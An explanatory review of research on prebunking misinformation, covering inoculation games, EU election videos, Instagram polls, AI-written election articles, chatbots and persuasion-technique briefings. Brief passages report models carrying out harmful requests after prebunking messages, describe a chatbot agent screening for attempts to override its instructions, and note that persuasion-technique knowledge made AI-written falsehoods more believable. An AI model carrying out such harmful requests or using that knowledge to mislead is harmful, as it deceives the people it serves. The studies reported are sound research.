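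Sun and colleagues also had to convert rating scales into "true" and "false" answers. On scales with an odd number of points, they treated the middle rating as missing and then excluded participants with missing values, which removed about 28% of participants. If prebunking changes how often people choose the middle rating, the remaining participants in the two groups are no longer comparable, and a difference between the groups may come partly from the exclusions.

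In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford admires the first synthesis's open data and preregistration but notes that its 33 experiments all come from one extended research group. Combining them would not correct a flaw they share, so they are much weaker evidence than 33 independent experiments would be. Stafford's example is false items with obvious but unrealistic signs of being false. People could learn to spot those signs and score better on every such test without getting any better at judging real news.

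This objection is good, but it does not explain the whole dispute. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis used experiments by the same group and reached the opposite conclusion. The difference must come partly from which experiments each team included. Simchon and colleagues included about four times as many experiments, some of them on videos, so they had a better chance of detecting a small gain. Stafford himself says the synthesis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

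Games and videos probably make people slightly better at telling apart the kinds of items that inoculation researchers write. It is much less certain that they make people better at judging ordinary news. Response bias did not change on average across the 33 experiments, which is reassuring, but that average can hide a game that makes people more doubtful. The *Bad News* trials give some reason to think that this game does.

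A synthesis by people outside both camps would help. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe one in progress that also uses individual answers. By June 2025 the synthesis covered 13 experiments on methods such as warning labels and media literacy training, but none on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions sharpen people's judgement or just make them sceptical.

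### A text that helped against one side

Texts have played a smaller part in this dispute. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested people on true and false statements that supported climate action, and on true and false statements that argued for delay. One of its inoculations, focused on accuracy, made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delay (an effect of 0.11), while their judgement of the other three kinds stayed practically the same.

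The text did not make people more doubtful of true statements, even those that argued for delay, so its effect was not general scepticism. It helped them reject false arguments for delay, but not false statements that favoured climate action. A test containing only true statements and false arguments for delay would not have revealed this, and researchers could have reported a general improvement in discernment.

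A government that prebunks only its opponents' falsehoods might likewise leave citizens no better at noticing when it misleads them, even though all its corrections would be accurate.

### What seems to improve discernment

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why *Bad News* does so little to improve discernment. First, it spends most of its time on spotting falsehoods and little on recognising what is true. Second, the techniques it teaches also appear in true news. Reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19, for example, was highly polarised, and polarisation is one of the game's six warning signs. Third, the game teaches explicit rules, but people often judge headlines better than chance even when they say they are guessing or following intuition. Practice on many examples might develop that intuition better than rules do.

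Feedback exercises address the first and third of these problems. In Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, some players of *Bad News* or a similar game, *Harmony Square*, also did an exercise with feedback. They were more discerning afterwards than people who had only played, mainly because they were better at recognising real news.

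Seabrooke and colleagues list three experiments with *Bad News*, in which discernment rose modestly, by 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations. The second increase was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, people who played without feedback did not improve in discernment and became considerably more doubtful (0.35), while those who received feedback became only somewhat more doubtful (0.16). In the third, players with feedback became slightly more willing to accept posts as true. Feedback may therefore limit the rise in doubt even where it adds little discernment.

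Another approach pairs inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether something is true. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) found that the combination made people better able to tell true claims from false ones, but neither method did so alone. This makes sense if inoculation teaches people to notice a technique, such as emotional language, and the prompt reminds them that it matters more whether the claim is true.

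Sun and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of accuracy prompts alone. Paying people was the only method in their synthesis that improved discernment without making them more doubtful. Payment doesn't teach people anything about the news, so some of their usual mistakes probably come from not trying very hard. Governments won't pay citizens for each headline they judge correctly, but trainers can compare the effects of their lessons with those of payment. If a lesson does no better than a small payment, it may be working only by making people more attentive.

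### The videos for the 2024 European elections

Videos are much easier to distribute than games, because advertisers can show them to people who didn't seek them out. Before the European Parliament elections in June 2024, a campaign by Google, its unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot reached more than 120 million YouTube users. One video explained scapegoating, another showed how taking information out of context can mislead, and a third covered personal attacks that discredit an opponent.

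Google's own surveys during the campaign found an average improvement of only 1.53%. If that held for the whole audience, it would amount to about 1.8 million people, and a side effect of the same size would affect just as many.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test of the videos, conducted three months after the election. The 19,735 participants, all aged 45 or over, watched either a prebunking video or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They then judged items written in pairs on the same topic, seeing one from each pair. In one pair, a headline blamed failing local businesses on teenagers' "online shopping addiction", while its counterpart gave the percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction.

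Participants rated how manipulative each item was and how willing they would be to share it. They also chose which technique it used from four answers: the relevant technique, two decoys and "None of the above". The table shows the effects of the 50-second videos in standard deviations. "Clean" items are not manipulative.

| Effect of the video | Scapegoating | Out of context | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
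| Manipulative items seem more manipulative | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Clean items seem more manipulative | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Correct technique chosen for manipulative items | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| "None of the above" chosen for clean items | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Willing to share manipulative items | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 (not significant) |
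| Willing to share clean items | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The results in the first two rows favor the videos, since viewers found manipulative items slightly more manipulative and did not become more suspicious of clean ones. This might still be partly because people gave more extreme answers. Among people who saw no prebunking video, clean items averaged between 3.6 and 3.9 on the seven-point scale, so close to the middle that more extreme answers would hardly have moved them. The data are public, so other researchers could check this by calculating AUC.

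The next two rows are less encouraging. Viewers were better at naming the technique in manipulative items, but they were also more likely to say that clean items used one. This was true of all six videos, including the 20-second versions tested in France, Germany and Italy. Participants were not good at this task to begin with, correctly choosing "None of the above" for only 39% to 58% of clean items, depending on the technique.

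Biddlestone and colleagues report improvements of up to 0.38 in what they call technique discernment, the largest effects in the study. But they calculate this measure by subtracting the percentage of correct answers on clean items from the percentage of correct answers on manipulative items, so it counts some errors as improvements. Someone who gets every item right scores 0 (100 − 100), while someone who sees scapegoating in every item, including the clean ones, scores 100 (100 − 0).

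The paper's standard deviations allow a rough conversion into percentage points. The long scapegoating video raised correct answers by about 14 points on manipulative items and lowered them by about 8 points on clean ones. The researchers' measure adds the gain and the loss together, which gives an apparent improvement of about 21 points after rounding. Subtracting the loss from the gain instead leaves about 6. The video still seems to have done more good than harm on this task, if people see as many manipulative items as clean ones. In an ordinary news feed, where clean items are far more common, the extra mistakes could easily outnumber the extra correct answers.

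When the researchers tested directly for scepticism, every video increased it on the technique question but not on the ratings. They suggest that the decoy answers confused people, and note that the clean items were not very reliable as a scale. However, people who had watched the football highlights saw the same decoys and items. A likelier explanation is that viewers had just learned a new word and then found it in the list of answers, which would make the effect partly a product of the question. Still, readers outside the laboratory might also misapply a newly learned label, for example by calling a fair accusation "scapegoating" because it blames somebody.

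The sharing results are mixed too. All six videos made people more willing to share clean items, so they did not simply make people more sceptical. But only one, the long video on missing context, made people less willing to share manipulative items, and the long scapegoating video made them slightly more willing. The researchers think the videos may have encouraged sharing in general.

Results also varied widely between countries. The lesson about missing context had an effect on technique discernment of 0.28 in Spain but −0.16 in Flemish-speaking Belgium. Several effects were stronger among left-leaning or politically tolerant viewers, and some appeared only among more educated viewers. A campaign can therefore have a small positive effect on average while doing nothing for some of the people it is most meant to reach.

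### Polls in social media feeds

Laboratory participants have to watch a prebunking video, while people on YouTube or Instagram can ignore it. Field experiments are therefore essential, but advertising systems restrict what researchers can ask viewers.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran the best-known field experiment for their 2022 paper. They used YouTube adverts to show short prebunking videos to people who followed US political news, then quizzed them within 24 hours. Viewers were about 5% to 10% better than a control group at recognising the manipulation technique their video had explained. The project's laboratory studies found a larger effect on recognition, with an average effect size of 0.50. Most of the videos did not lead people to mislabel content free of manipulation, but the one about personal attacks did.

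van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tried a similar method on Instagram, with funding from Jigsaw. They showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It warned them about frightening language, using an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, a poll showed them another invented headline and asked which technique it used. The two possible answers were "fearmongering", which was correct, and "false dilemma".

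In the treatment group, 60% of the 403 people who answered chose "fearmongering", compared with 38% of the 403 in the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later the difference was 22 points, though the researchers could not tell whether the same people had answered.

The two groups were not alike, however. The researchers assigned people by birth month because Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment. In the treatment group, they polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, while people in the control group did not have to watch anything. People who watch half of an advertisement about manipulation may already know more about the subject or be more willing to think about a quiz. Those who had watched half of the video were also more than twice as likely to answer the poll. Some of the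 21 points may therefore reflect who watched the video rather than what they learned from it.

The poll has a bigger problem, which perfect random assignment would not fix. It contained only one headline, which was manipulative, and people could only choose between two accusations against it. The poll can therefore measure how often people correctly answer "fearmongering", but not how often they would give that answer about an accurate report of something frightening.

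The published result doesn't show whether the video made people better at recognising fearmongering or only more likely to say "fearmongering", because the researchers didn't test an accurate headline. Suppose they had tested one, such as a hospital's warning that a heatwave could kill hundreds of people, and 20% of the control group had called it fearmongering. If 38% of the treatment group had done so, *d'* would be about 0.54 in both groups, and the video would have made people use the label more often without making them any better at recognising fearmongering. If the treatment group's figure had also been 20%, its *d'* would be about 1.08, a large improvement over the control group.

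van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a single question with two answers limits what they can measure, and that emotional content is not always fallacious. They cite Simchon and colleagues' synthesis as evidence that inoculation does not cause undue scepticism. But that is evidence about other trials, and it cannot reveal how this video affected people's trust in accurate warnings.

Researchers could improve the poll without asking each person more questions. They could show a manipulative headline to half of each group and an accurate but alarming one to the other half, with "no manipulation" among the answers. This would measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each group. The poll would need more respondents, but showing the Instagram video cost only $8.25 per thousand views, so a government or company that could afford the campaign could probably afford the larger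 poll.

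## What trials of AI-written and AI-delivered prebunking found

Two experiments from 2024 suggest very different effects of AI on people's beliefs. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model caught most of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, they believed that headline less. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

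Neither experiment tested prebunking, because people saw the verdicts alongside the headlines in one and already believed the theory in the other. Researchers have since tested AI on claims people haven't yet encountered, using models to write warnings about election rumours, debate health myths with users, and work out which persuasion techniques a warning should cover. The results on false claims are mostly encouraging, but there is much less evidence on whether people still believe true ones.

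### How the election system works

The most detailed evidence comes from two trials that Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair, Sander van der Linden and R. Michael Alvarez ran before the 2024 US presidential election. Van der Linden also co-wrote the favourable synthesis of inoculation experiments, so these trials are not independent of it. The article trial, reported in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), tested AI-written articles on 4,293 registered voters. The chatbot trial, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), tested both AI-written articles and a chatbot on 5,432 voters.

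To develop the system's prompt, the researchers gave a model draft instructions and a human-written article promoting a rumour, and asked for an article that would inoculate readers against the rumour. If the output was unsatisfactory, they edited the instructions rather than the output, and tried again until the model produced an article they did not want to change. In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar explains that the hard part was getting the model to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

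The researchers could reuse the finished prompt for other rumours. Each time, they supplied a new rumour article and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) answers to common questions about election security. In the article trial, articles that people had reviewed for the particular rumour worked no better than those the model wrote with the finished prompt without that review.

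This could save a lot of work, but the researchers compared how far the articles changed belief, not how accurate they were. An article with a factual mistake might lower belief in a rumour as much as a correct one would, so the result is no reason for an election office to publish such articles without reading them.

The chatbot used the same articles and CISA facts, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, generated its replies. The system divides the work among three agents, each with its own job:

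- One agent reads the user's message and classifies it, for example as an answer, a question, a disagreement or something off-topic. It also looks for frustration and for attempts to make the chatbot ignore its instructions.
- Another keeps track of the script. It records which question is active and whether the user has answered it, then decides whether to follow up, ask again or move on.
- The last one writes the reply, using the conversation so far, the relevant article, the CISA facts and the instruction from the agent that tracks the script.

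Suppose a user objects that a lawsuit found thousands of non-citizens on the voter rolls. The reading agent would mark this as a disagreement, the tracking agent would probably stay on the same rumour, and the writing agent would answer from the article and the facts. In the script, the chatbot offers a refresher on claims of election fraud, presents arguments against one rumour and then another, asks for reactions, and finally asks whether the user's view of the claims has changed. Users can skip questions.

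The script makes conversations more alike, which helps researchers compare them, but the wording can still vary. The writing agent can also draw on other things GPT-4o has learned, so some of what it writes to users may come from neither the article nor CISA.

### What the chatbot trial found

YouGov, a polling company, surveyed the 5,432 voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two topics, non-citizens voting or inaccurate voter rolls. The rumours on the first topic were about Arizona and Nevada, and those on the second were about dead "ghost" voters and voters more than 150 years old. About nine in ten people got the chatbot and the rest got articles. The control group's AI content covered making a voting plan and voting rights for people with felony convictions.

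Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours on their topic. They rated how far they agreed with rumours from both topics and how confident they were that votes across the country would be counted accurately. YouGov reached 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after the election. The table gives the effect of prebunking relative to the control group, with articles and chatbots combined. The paper describes all three scales as running from 0 to 10.

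| Outcome | Straight after the rumour articles | At recontact |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with targeted rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with untargeted rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

Agreement with the targeted rumours started at 4.7 on average. After people read the rumour articles, it rose by about 0.19 points in the control group but fell by about 0.13 among those who had received prebunking, so prebunking slightly more than cancelled the articles' effect. Prebunking lowered agreement by almost the same amount among Democrats (0.29), independents (0.30) and Republicans (0.31), even though Republicans started at about 7 and Democrats at about 2.5.

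These changes are small. A Republican who rated a rumour 7 out of 10 would on average have rated it about 6.7 after prebunking, and would still have mostly agreed with it. But the effect seems fairly solid. It was about the same size (0.32) among the 2,017 people who passed both of the survey's attention checks, and in that group it had not faded at recontact (0.33).

The article trial found a somewhat larger effect, about half a point, which shrank but was still significant a week later. It covered five rumours, and the articles promoting them were probably more persuasive. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that the researchers adapted the articles from stories on Breitbart, a right-wing news site. Agreement with the assigned rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunking group. Nearly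 all of the benefit came from preventing a rise, as inoculation theory predicts.

The 2024 paper reports the control group's rise as about five standard deviations, which would be enormous. That figure comes from dividing the rise by 0.09, which must be the standard error of the mean, not the standard deviation of people's answers. The paper also reports a small prebunking effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

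### The untargeted rumours

In the table, prebunking appears to have worked better against rumours it did not mention than against those it did. This would be surprising, and it probably comes from a difference in scales.

Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the untargeted rumours for one half of the sample were the targeted rumours for the other half. Average agreement before treatment should therefore have been about 4.7 for both, but the regression results in the paper's appendix imply an average of about 9.6 for untargeted rumours. The untargeted score is probably the sum of two rumours' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 20, because an average of 9.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 would mean nearly everyone was convinced that the rumours were true. If so, the effect per rumour was about 0.24 straight away, slightly less than for targeted rumours, and 0.22 at recontact, about the same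 as for targeted rumours.

The effect on untargeted rumours is interesting even at half the published size. Linegar and colleagues see it as evidence that prebunking builds wider resistance to election misinformation. That would fit the early inoculation experiments in which refuting some objections also protected people against new ones. But McGuire found no protection against new objections when the attack came in the same sitting, as it did in this trial.

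There are at least two other explanations. One is that the chatbot may have partly addressed the untargeted rumours too, because it had general CISA facts about election safeguards, some of which may apply to both topics. For example, someone who learns how officials check voter registrations has a reason to doubt stories about both dead voters and non-citizen voters.

People may instead have become more sceptical of anything bad they heard about elections, whether or not it was true. The trial cannot rule this out because, according to its appendix, the survey included no questions about true but unwelcome claims. The questions covered false rumours, confidence in the vote count, and whether people felt that government represented them.

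The results in the table don't show whether prebunking made people more discerning or just slower to believe bad news about elections. The researchers could have tested this by adding an accurate report that a county had mailed thousands of ballots with a candidate's name missing. If prebunking had lowered belief in the rumours but not in that report, people would have become more discerning. If belief in the report had also fallen by a quarter of a point, people would have become slower to believe bad news about elections, which would have benefited election officials whether or not they had done their jobs well.

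In the article trial, Linegar and colleagues also measured confidence in true facts about the election and report that it rose, so the articles did not make people doubt everything they heard. But those facts were reassuring, so greater trust in election officials could explain both the increased confidence in them and the reduced belief in rumours. A trial would need to include true claims that embarrass election officials to distinguish better judgement from greater trust in officials.

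### Confidence in elections

Confidence that votes will be counted accurately is an attitude, and raising it brings people closer to the truth only if the count is honest. A government that had rigged an election could run this trial, obtain the same gain of 0.16 and call it a success, even though officials had tampered with the count and participants were now further from the truth.

The survey scores don't show whether more confidence was justified. In this case it probably was, since research cited by Linegar and colleagues found little evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections.

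The gain also shrank to 0.05 and was no longer significant among people who passed both attention checks. It appeared only for the national count, not for people's own ballots or those in their county. The researchers think this is because the rumours were about national results, which is plausible.

After the election, the result affected confidence in the count far more than the prebunking did. Republicans, whose candidate had won, became much more confident, going from slightly less confident than otherwise similar Democrats before the election to about 0.8 points more confident after it. Political scientists call this the winner effect. A shift this large could easily hide a lasting effect of prebunking, but it also shows how little this kind of confidence depends on evidence about how officials count votes.

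In the article trial, confidence fell in both groups after people read the rumours, from 6.62 to 6.25 in the control group and from 6.69 to 6.52 in the prebunking group. The 2024 version of the paper says that prebunking "increased confidence in election integrity". The abstract of the published version, which appears in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, says more accurately that it "modestly offset declines". Caltech also overstates the effect on confidence by describing it as still measurable a week later. In the 2024 paper, the effects on belief in rumours and in true election facts lasted at least a week, but the effect on confidence in the national count was no longer significant by then.

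### Articles against chatbots

The chatbot trial found no sign that chatbots worked better than articles against rumours, although the researchers had predicted that they would work better overall. In one analysis, articles lowered agreement with targeted rumours by 0.61 points and chatbots by 0.27. But chatbots raised confidence in the national count by 0.16, while articles had no effect on it.

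The article groups had only 624 people, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot groups, so the estimates for articles are imprecise. The true effect of articles on the targeted rumours could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. The safest conclusion is that articles did about as well as chatbots. The article trial supports this, because it found a half-point effect with more than 2,000 people in each group, although it used different rumours.

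The chatbot's effect was modest partly because almost a third of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded these people, along with those who had spent less than five seconds on an article page, the overall effect on targeted rumours rose from 0.32 to 0.46. But people chose whether to engage, and a slightly smaller share did so with the prebunking chatbot (67%) than with the control chatbot (71%), so the groups behind the higher figure were no longer purely random.

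For an election office countering a rumour, an article is cheaper than a chatbot, easier to check before publication and apparently no less effective. The team is nevertheless working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions about their state's laws and procedures, according to Caltech.

The trial is less informative about what an ordinary AI assistant could do. Its chatbot followed a fixed script on two rumours, which is closer to an article with pauses than to the open conversations in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment. Linegar and colleagues also limited the chatbot to factual material about elections, a restriction an operator could remove. They suggest this restriction partly explains why their effects were smaller than those in open-ended persuasion studies.

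### A chatbot that debates health claims

Few trials have directly tested AI-generated inoculation against health misinformation so far, as *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a system by Malek and colleagues that sorts COVID-19 misinformation by theme and writes explanations to counter it. One of its models classified misinformation with 98% accuracy, but the researchers used stored datasets and did not test whether the explanations changed what people believed or did.

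In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on only 65 people. Their website, MindFort, offered four short lessons, each about a different health topic. Every participant tried more than one way of learning, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each.

Each lesson began with a true health claim, and participants rated how certain they were of it on the 15-point scale McGuire had used. They then received one of three treatments or none. In the reading treatment, they read educational material that supported the claim. In the writing treatment, they researched arguments against the claim and wrote refutations. In the chatbot treatment, they debated with "Forty", a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to guide them in working out and practising their own replies. Participants then rated their certainty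 again, read a persuasive five-paragraph text that attacked the claim and misused scientific citations, and gave a final rating.

After the researchers adjusted for how susceptible people initially were, the chatbot produced more resistance to the attack than reading or writing did. They call its advantage over the older methods "nuanced", which seems right for a sample of this size. They presented the attack immediately after the treatment, so the trial does not show whether the resistance lasts.

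The comparison with writing is more useful than the comparison with reading. Reading was not interactive, unlike the chatbot, and it also supported the claim instead of refuting objections. McGuire had already found that supporting arguments give little protection. Writing did involve refutation, so any advantage the chatbot had over writing is more likely to come from the conversation.

Szabó and colleagues also studied the conversations and identified adaptability, independence, trust and friction as the main influences on how the method worked. Trust and independence could easily conflict. The method is supposed to teach people to answer false claims for themselves, but someone who trusts the chatbot completely has less reason to do so and may adopt its answers instead, which would still look like resistance in the final rating.

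This trial did measure belief in true claims, but only those that the lessons defended. A high final rating means that the defence held. A chatbot might defend a mistaken claim just as well, as with McGuire's advice about yearly chest X-rays. To test judgement, the trial would have needed to include some false health claims or some correct attacks.

### A briefing on persuasion techniques

Of these approaches, only the third has tested people on a mixture of true and false claims that the lesson had not covered. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, began with 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o listed the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the resulting 28,000 descriptions into 48 strategies, which the team arranged in 13 groups.

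Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Some techniques tended to occur together. Conspiracy theories, for example, often came with fabricated information and appeals to fear. This was true in all 15 languages with enough claims to check.

In July 2026 they tested whether this knowledge helps people. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups:

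- no briefing;
- a prompt to think about accuracy;
- a briefing on the 13 groups of techniques, with three practice claims and feedback;
- a reminder that the use of a persuasion technique does not make a claim false;
- the full briefing, which combined the techniques and the reminder.

Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, seven true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The full briefing did not significantly improve discernment on average. The discernment gap was 0.23 points larger than with no briefing (*p* = 0.39 after correction for multiple tests). On claims about topics that participants called unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points larger (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar topics, it was only 0.04 points larger. The accuracy prompt made no detectable difference on either kind of topic.

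Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, which is the most reassuring result in any of these trials. The researchers could also rule out a change of more than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. That margin is wide, since Lu and colleagues' synthesis put the average benefit of inoculation for discernment at only 0.20. The test could not rule out a fall of 0.1, which could matter where nearly all news is true.

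The average result looks slightly better when measured by AUC, the chance that a participant would rate a true claim above a false one. AUC rose from 76% with no briefing to 80% with the full briefing. This difference was just significant (*p* = 0.047), but it was a secondary test, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

The stronger result for unfamiliar claims also needs some caution. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which counts in its favour. However, participants reported their familiarity with a topic only after reading the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. Dropout was also higher in the groups that had to study the techniques (15%, compared with 8% in the others), which may have left those groups with more motivated participants.

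GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in the test, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The researchers made them similar in length, but participants could still have learned to tell an AI's style from a journalist's. Real falsehoods written by people might be harder to spot, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge by limiting their conclusion to AI-generated misinformation.

AI-written test items that are supposed to be false can also turn out to be true. Kanaan and colleagues used several models to generate stories intended to be misleading, then audited 150 of them. They judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and eight misleading, and found none that were verifiably false. Anyone who uses AI to write false items for a test therefore has to check each one.

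The title of Guo and colleagues' paper overstates the results. The briefing did not make people noticeably more cynical. It may have improved their judgement of unfamiliar claims a little, but a larger trial would have to confirm that, preferably one that measured familiarity before the briefing.

### Persuasion is not proof of falsehood

Guo and colleagues included the reminder because people also use persuasion techniques to make true claims. A doctor who says that smoking will kill you is rightly appealing to authority and fear. People who learn to associate these techniques with falsehood might reject accurate warnings, much as some viewers of the European election videos saw manipulation in headlines that contained none.

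The clearest evidence for the reminder comes from AI models, not people. Before the human experiment, the researchers gave the same kinds of briefing to two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rated claims as 50 simulated Americans, whose profiles came from real survey answers.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash cover claims for which the model reported having no facts to go on. Briefing the model on the techniques without the reminder made its judgement worse. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall, so the discernment gap halved from 0.88 to 0.44. Adding the reminder, one short instruction, increased the gap to 1.96, as the model rated true claims higher and false ones lower.

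The reminder mattered less for GPT-4o-mini. The techniques alone widened its discernment gap from 0.77 to 1.61, and adding the reminder widened it to 2.06. But AUC was about the same with and without the reminder (0.81 to 0.82, up from 0.68 with no briefing). The reminder seems to have spread out the model's ratings without improving how it ranked the claims, and this kind of change makes the gap misleading.

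In the human trial, the techniques alone did not detectably lower belief in true claims, so there is no evidence from that trial that the reminder is necessary. But the reminder is only one sentence long, and an operator who does not know how a particular model or audience will react has little reason to leave it out.

The two experiments also show that testing a message on simulated people can mislead. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points among Americans simulated by GPT-4o-mini and by 0.23 points among real ones, so a campaign that relied on the simulation would have expected more than five times the actual benefit.

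Models may also respond to prebunking differently from people. Kanaan and colleagues gave some models prebunking messages that combined a warning, an AI-generated example of misinformation and a refutation. The example and refutation are central to inoculation in people, but the messages containing them did no better than a plain forewarning at preventing harmful actions by the models. Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out 16% or 11% of the harmful requests after these messages, depending on the kind of example, compared with 7% after the forewarning alone.

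Knowledge of persuasion techniques can also help people who want to mislead. Guo and colleagues found that giving an AI this knowledge made its falsehoods slightly more believable to simulated readers, but that briefing those readers lowered their belief by more than the knowledge had raised it. The test contained only false claims, so it measured whether readers disbelieved them, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones. The researchers release the detailed materials only on request, after considering who wants them and why.

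### Which trials measured belief in true claims

All four trials with human participants measured belief in false claims or resistance to a misleading attack. Their evidence on true claims is much more uneven, and the largest trial, which tested a chatbot, provides none.

| Trial | Participants | What the AI did | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linegar and colleagues, article trial | 4,293 | Wrote the articles | Measured for true election facts; rose |
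| Linegar and colleagues, chatbot trial | 5,432 | Wrote the articles and held the conversations | Not measured |
| Szabó and colleagues | 65 | Debated with users | Measured only for the claims that the lessons defended; held up best with the chatbot, after adjustment |
| Guo and colleagues | 749 | Identified the techniques for the briefing | Measured for seven true claims per person; unchanged |

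## Who chooses what to warn people against

A government can tilt public opinion using only accurate prebunking messages, because it chooses which falsehoods to refute. Suppose it expects twelve false claims about its flood defences. Six blame ministers for things they did not do, such as cancelling a river barrier, and six credit them with things they did not achieve, such as ending floods in a particular town. Without a warning, 40% of people would believe each claim. A warning cuts that to 30%, but the government can issue only six warnings. The table shows how many of the false claims an average person would believe.

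| Where the warnings go | Claims that hurt the government | Claims that help it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Three on each side | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| All six on claims that hurt it | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Aiming all six warnings at false claims against the government prevents as many false beliefs as splitting them evenly between claims for and against it, so a test covering all twelve claims would show the same improvement either way. But the first approach would leave people believing a third more falsehoods in the government's favour than against it. Someone checking the six messages individually would find no mistakes.

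This kind of bias is hard to spot. In *Foolproof*, a critical review in Boston Review of Sander van der Linden's book of the same name, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that cherry-picking works because the facts are real and nobody sees how the speaker selected them. With an AI assistant, the selection is even harder to see because each user gets only the warnings relevant to their own question.

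It makes more sense to select claims by how many people are likely to meet them and how much harm they could do than to refute equal numbers from each side, which would not guarantee fairness. If the government's opponents spread ten serious falsehoods and its supporters spread two, an even split would leave most of them unanswered. The definition of harm can still introduce bias. For example, "claims that undermine trust in public institutions" sounds impartial but would benefit the government, because it would rarely cover a minister's false boast.

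### Ruling on a claim before the evidence is in

Claim-based prebunking also requires someone to decide what is false, often before the evidence is settled. This is easy when the office sending the warning runs what the claim is about. An election office, for example, knows whether people can vote by text message because it runs the vote. Deciding what is false is much harder when the claim is about a new disease or a war.

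On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It advised people to keep a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. By the end of 2021, its own website said that the virus could spread through the air in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. A full prebunking message based on the early advice might have run:

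> You may see posts claiming that COVID-19 hangs in the air. This is false. The virus travels in heavy droplets that soon fall to the ground. These posts spread because they frighten people.

People who believed this would have seen little reason to open a window. They would also have learned to treat the scientists who warned about airborne spread as scaremongers, and might have been slower to listen when the official advice changed. The WHO had no obvious interest in being wrong, so even a well-meaning body can make this mistake.

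An older case shows that officials can go wrong even when they reason from a true premise. In 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that reports of mass executions in gas chambers reminded him of First World War stories about human corpses being used to make fat. He called those stories "a grotesque lie" (Yeoman, 2022, *fake news history*). He was right about the corpse stories, but the reports of gas chambers were true.

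A prebunking message built on this comparison would have taught people to dismiss reports of the Holocaust while it was happening, even though almost every sentence in the message could have been accurate. It could have said that wartime propagandists invent atrocities, that the public had fallen for such a story before, and that people would soon hear another.

Officials' early warnings can also be right. Big Think mentions 2022 warnings to international leaders that Russia would likely use fake information to justify invading Ukraine. But in 2003 the US and British governments were just as insistent that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and nobody found any stockpiles after the invasion. The public could not inspect the intelligence in either case, so people had no good way to tell which warning was sound.

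Officials could reduce the risk by saying what they don't yet know. Van der Linden and colleagues count the headline about the doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination as misinformation, though it correctly said that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. An honest warning at that point would have been that some people die soon after any common event, and that nobody yet knew whether this death was related to the vaccine.

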